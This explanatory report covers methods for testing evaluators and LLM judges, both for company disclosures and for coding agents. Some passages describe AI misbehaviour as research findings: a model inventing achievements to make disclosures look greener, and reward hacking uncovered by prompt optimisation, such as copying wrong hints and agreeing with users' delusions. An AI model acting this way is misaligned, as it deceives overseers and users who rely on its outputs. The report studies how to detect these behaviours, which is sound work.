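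The correction can make a suspected bias look smaller. Reber and colleagues found that length affects reward models' scores much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests. They think the apparent preference for long answers may come mostly from other differences between the two groups.

Their method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Company disclosures could easily break the first assumption. When Chuang and colleagues had a model make climate disclosures look greener, it invented achievements, which is less likely when a model makes a text plainer. Someone therefore has to compare the claims in each pair of texts. This checking is likely to be the main cost, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

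An LLM can also produce the versions with changed facts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses one to worsen a single relevant attribute of an answer while changing as little else as possible. The paper trains a reward model on these rewrites, but they would work equally well in a test. For many compliance texts, a tester only needs to edit a number, such as changing "all 14 suppliers" to "3 of 14 suppliers", and see whether the score falls.

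Even a perfect result covers only the features that someone thought to vary. The test also measures how the evaluator responds to reported facts, so an evaluator could pass and still give credit for a false number.

### Outcome labels and undetected violations

Testing whether an evaluator accepts false numbers requires evidence from outside the document. The tester collects cases with known outcomes, runs the evaluator on the documents and calculates the share of violators it accepts, which is the false positive rate. With 100 confirmed violators, the margin of error on that rate is about 10 percentage points, and even that many confirmed cases of greenwashing would be hard to find.

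Outcome labels have their own bias, because authorities record only the violations they detect:

recorded rate = true violation rate × detection rate.

Suppose 100 companies publish polished reports and 100 publish plain ones, and 20 in each group break the law. Inspectors decide whom to visit partly by reading the reports, so they catch 10 violators in the plain group and 5 in the polished group. The records then show a violation rate of 10% for the plain group and 5% for the polished group. An evaluator that rewards polish will appear to predict good conduct, although the true violation rate was 20% in both groups.

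Records of real penalties could hide a similar difference. Xu and colleagues found that greenwashing flags from their system, DeepGreen, had a less significant link with environmental penalties among large companies. Size may protect a company from penalties, or flagged large companies may pollute less than flagged small ones. Penalty records can't distinguish between these explanations, but inspecting a random sample of companies could, because the detection rate would no longer depend on what a company wrote.

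Another option is to use a measure available for every company. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, argue that labels based on scandals and lawsuits capture only the extreme cases. They studied 200 large European companies in carbon-intensive sectors and subtracted each company's standardised emissions performance from its standardised CDP score. A large positive gap means a company's disclosure looks better than its emissions performance.

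Members of flagship stock indices had a wider gap (coefficient 0.78), and companies that used more renewable energy had a narrower one (−0.31). When the researchers replaced the CDP score with a commercial environmental rating of the same companies, the index effect disappeared but the renewable energy effect remained. Both analyses used the same emissions data, so conclusions can depend on the choice of disclosure score even when the outcome measure is good. The researchers also chose their model from 421 candidates, so the reported significance levels overstate the strength of the evidence.

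Software tests provide much cheaper outcome labels, but some of those labels are wrong. In Li's study of judges for coding agents, GPT-5.5 reviewed 175 patches that had passed the projects' tests but that most of the judges had rejected, and it disagreed with the tests on 86. Those were the most doubtful cases, and GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, so the tests' error rate across all patches is probably far lower. But the result suggests that someone should read a sample of the disputed cases before counting them all as judge errors.

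### Holding out whole authors, sectors and years

Developers often divide documents at random into training and test sets. A company's 2021 report may then be in the training set and its nearly identical 2022 report in the test set, so a classifier can score well by recognising the company. To prevent this, developers can keep all of a company's documents in the same set. Leaving entire sectors out of the training set tests whether the classifier depends on one industry's vocabulary, and leaving out the latest years tests whether it still works after companies change how they write.

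Scores usually fall when a classifier is tested on a group outside its training data, as they did when models trained on A3CG were tested on new categories of claim. A fall shows that the classifier had learned patterns specific to the training group, though some of those patterns may have been legitimate. A stable score, as with the modern slavery classifiers in Britain and Canada, can't rule out reliance on phrases that every group uses.

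The method needs no new labels, but it makes the results less certain. If a test set has m documents from each company, and the evaluator's errors on documents from the same company have a pairwise correlation of r, then n documents contain about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 10 reports from each of 100 companies and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 reports contain about as much information as 1,000/5.5, or 182, independent reports.

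A tester can't divide an LLM judge's training set, and the judge may have read about a company's later troubles during its original training. Some researchers therefore hide names and numbers in the documents they show it. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this by having GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimate how likely a credit downgrade was in the following twelve months. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes.

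The estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than the estimates from masked ones. When the researchers put both in the same regression, only the original estimates remained significant. If A is the masked score, R is the original score and both have a standard deviation of 1, then

A = ρR + u,

where ρ is their correlation and u is the part of A that is unrelated to R. If A contains no useful information beyond R, it explains ρ² as much of the variation in outcomes. With a correlation of 0.8, masking would lose 36% of the explanatory power.

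Wu and colleagues illustrate what masking removes with an announcement of 10,000 job cuts, which may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. With the company's name and the number hidden, the two announcements are identical. The researchers attributed about 59% of the loss to the model interpreting the same passage differently, and the rest to its citing different evidence or none.

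A drop in accuracy after masking is weak evidence that a judge was relying on reputation. Masking may not even hide the company, since Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models can often identify it anyway. Documents published after the model's training cutoff provide a cleaner test, but the tester may have to wait a year or more for the outcomes.

### Evidence that the author did not write

Suppose the clothing retailer claims that auditors visited all 14 of its suppliers, but the audit firm's log lists three visits. A tester can give the evaluator the claim alone, the log alone, both together, and the log with a different retailer's claim. If the verdict on the claim is the same with and without the log, the evaluator isn't using the log. If adding the claim to the log changes the verdict even though the two conflict, the evaluator gives the claim too much weight. The other retailer's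 claim is a control, as in Li's experiment with coding agents' closing messages.

That experiment and *Gaming the Judge* had very different results, so a developer needs to run the test on their own judge and task. Li recommends this rather than assuming that an agent's account does harm.

Removing the author's account gives results that are harder to interpret than those from adding evidence, because the account may contain honest explanations that help a judge recognise successful work. Removing part of a text can also change how a model processes the rest, as the masking experiment suggests.

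Outside evidence must also be independent of the author, which rules out the company's other reports. The cost of such evidence varies widely. An agent's action log already exists, while an independent visit to a factory abroad may cost thousands of dollars and cover one site on one day.

### Paired audits of current work

A developer who buys outcome labels once, measures a judge's error rates and uses them to correct all later scores can end up with less accurate comparisons between agents. Li tested this correction with three judges and 20 pairs of old and new coding agents, which gave 60 comparisons. Applying the judge's error rates on the old agent to the new one raised the average error in the estimated difference between them from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

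The reason is visible in the formula. Let p be an agent's true success rate, TPR the share of successes that the judge accepts, and FPR its false positive rate. The judge then accepts a share

q = FPR + J · p, where J = TPR − FPR.

If the error rates are known, solving for p gives the true success rate. A developer who has measured them only on the old agent will estimate the new agent's success rate as

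(q_new − FPR_old) / J_old.

The error in this estimate is δ / J_old, with

δ = ΔTPR · p_new + ΔFPR · (1 − p_new),

where ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the changes in the two rates between the old agent and the new one. Dividing by a small J turns a small change in the judge's behaviour into a large error.

Suppose the old agent succeeds on 50% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of its successes and 60% of its failures, so J is 0.3. The new agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, but its failures are more convincing, and the judge accepts 92% of its successes and 70% of its failures. The judge therefore accepts 75.0% of the old agent's work and 83.2% of the new agent's. The raw difference of 8.2 points is close to the true difference of 10. The correction puts the new agent's success rate at (0.832 − 0.6)/0.3, or 77.3%, which makes the improvement look like 27.3 points.

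The judges in Li's comparisons had typical J values of only 0.19 to 0.38. Some of the added error came from sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies. In simulations of judges whose behaviour did not depend on the agent, the correction raised the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with the actual factor of 5.2. The increase also depends on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped responding before it finished the task, but on the patches it assessed, the correction raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

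Uncorrected scores can mislead a developer too. In one pair, the new agent's solve rate was 0.4 points lower than the old one's according to the software tests, but 9.6 points higher according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. In simulated customer service for shops, GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the benchmark's own measure put it 9 points behind. GPT-6 Sol had penalised Claude for breaking a rule that the benchmark ignored. The developer has to decide which standard to use before measuring the error in either score.

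Li recommends auditing the comparison itself. The developer draws tasks at random, determines how both versions actually did on each, and averages the differences. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference can make this estimate more precise by adding the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks. The audited tasks are used to set the weight given to those verdicts, so a biased judge doesn't bias the result.

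The judge saves little labelling. With 80 audited coding tasks, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 5%. Suppose two versions differ by 5 points overall and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. To detect the difference reliably in a pool of 300 tasks, a developer would have to audit about 217 without a judge and 202 with a fairly informative one. To show that the difference would hold on future tasks, the developer would have to audit 778 without the judge and 613 with it. Li suggests about 40 tasks as a rough minimum, because the intervals become unreliable in smaller audits.

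Some developers check a judge by having it grade the same set of old, labelled work at regular intervals. This shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether new work has become harder to grade. A regulator faces the same limitation, because error rates measured on reports from 2022 may not apply to reports that companies draft with AI in 2026.

### Optimising a prompt against the judge

The tests so far check for weaknesses that someone already suspects. Training a model against a judge can uncover others, but it changes billions of parameters that nobody can read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) leave the model unchanged and instead optimise its written instructions, which people can read.

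The testers use GEPA, a method that needs two models. One performs a batch of tasks under the current instructions. The other reads the answers and their rewards, then proposes better instructions. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, GEPA tests it on separate tasks and adds it to a pool. It then picks another version from the pool to improve, choosing among those that scored best on at least one task, which preserves several different strategies. When the budget runs out, the testers read the version with the highest average reward.

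One of the three experiments used an LLM judge that could be persuaded. The model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases, then list reasons why each phrase might be invalid. The judge read these reasons along with the chain, so listing them honestly could lower the score. The other two experiments rewarded the model for copying wrong answers from hints and for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI.

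When GEPA's instructions led to frequent reward hacking, the instructions usually described the trick openly. Models that learned the same tricks through reinforcement learning described them less consistently in their reasoning. GEPA needed 20 to 160 times fewer answers from the model than reinforcement learning did. Deleting the passages that described the trick from the instructions reduced the hacking and raised the true reward, although the model that deleted them had been told which trick to look for.

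These results all come from one 30-billion-parameter model and apply to simple tricks that a model can carry out without reasoning. In two of the three experiments, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so the method can miss weaknesses that training would find. Most runs also used a prompt telling the optimising model to look for reward hacks, because it otherwise seemed to avoid suggesting them.

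Optimised instructions may also leave out anything the model already does. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself under any instructions, so there was no need for the optimised ones to discourage it. Optimised instructions for compliance texts could likewise leave out promotional prose if the model writes that way by default.

A regulator could apply the method to a disclosure judge by giving a model a fixed list of facts about a company and optimising its instructions for writing the report to raise the judge's score. Starting from instructions to write plainly would make a preference for promotional prose easier to see. The result would be reassuring if the optimised instructions were to quote the meter readings, but not if they were to describe plans as work in progress. The method could also supplement the exposure calculations that developers can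 make before training, because those cover only tricks that someone has already listed.

### An order for running the tests

Cost and waiting time suggest a sensible order for a regulator that wants to use an evaluator on company reports.

1. Draw a random sample of companies and start collecting outcome labels at once, because inspections take months. The sample must not depend on the evaluator's scores.
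2. Run the keyword, length and company-name baselines, and retest the evaluator with whole companies, sectors and recent years held out. If the keyword baseline comes within the margin of error, improve the labels before spending money on anything else.
3. Optimise a prompt against the evaluator and list the features that raise its score.
4. Put those features into a crossed rewrite test on one or two hundred reports. Set the largest acceptable effect of wording in advance, for example a quarter of the effect of substance, and have a person check the facts in every pair.
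5. For companies near the pass mark, add evidence that the company did not write and see whether the verdict changes.
6. Compare the evaluator's verdicts with the outcome labels from the random sample, and draw a new sample every reporting year.

A laboratory that uses its judge to supply a training reward has reason to start with prompt optimisation, because training will put the same optimisation pressure on the judge within days. It can usually run software tests or inspect a database easily, so it can also run a paired audit on every new version of an agent. If labels are scarce, it should use them on the newest agent's work, where error rates measured on older versions are least likely to apply.
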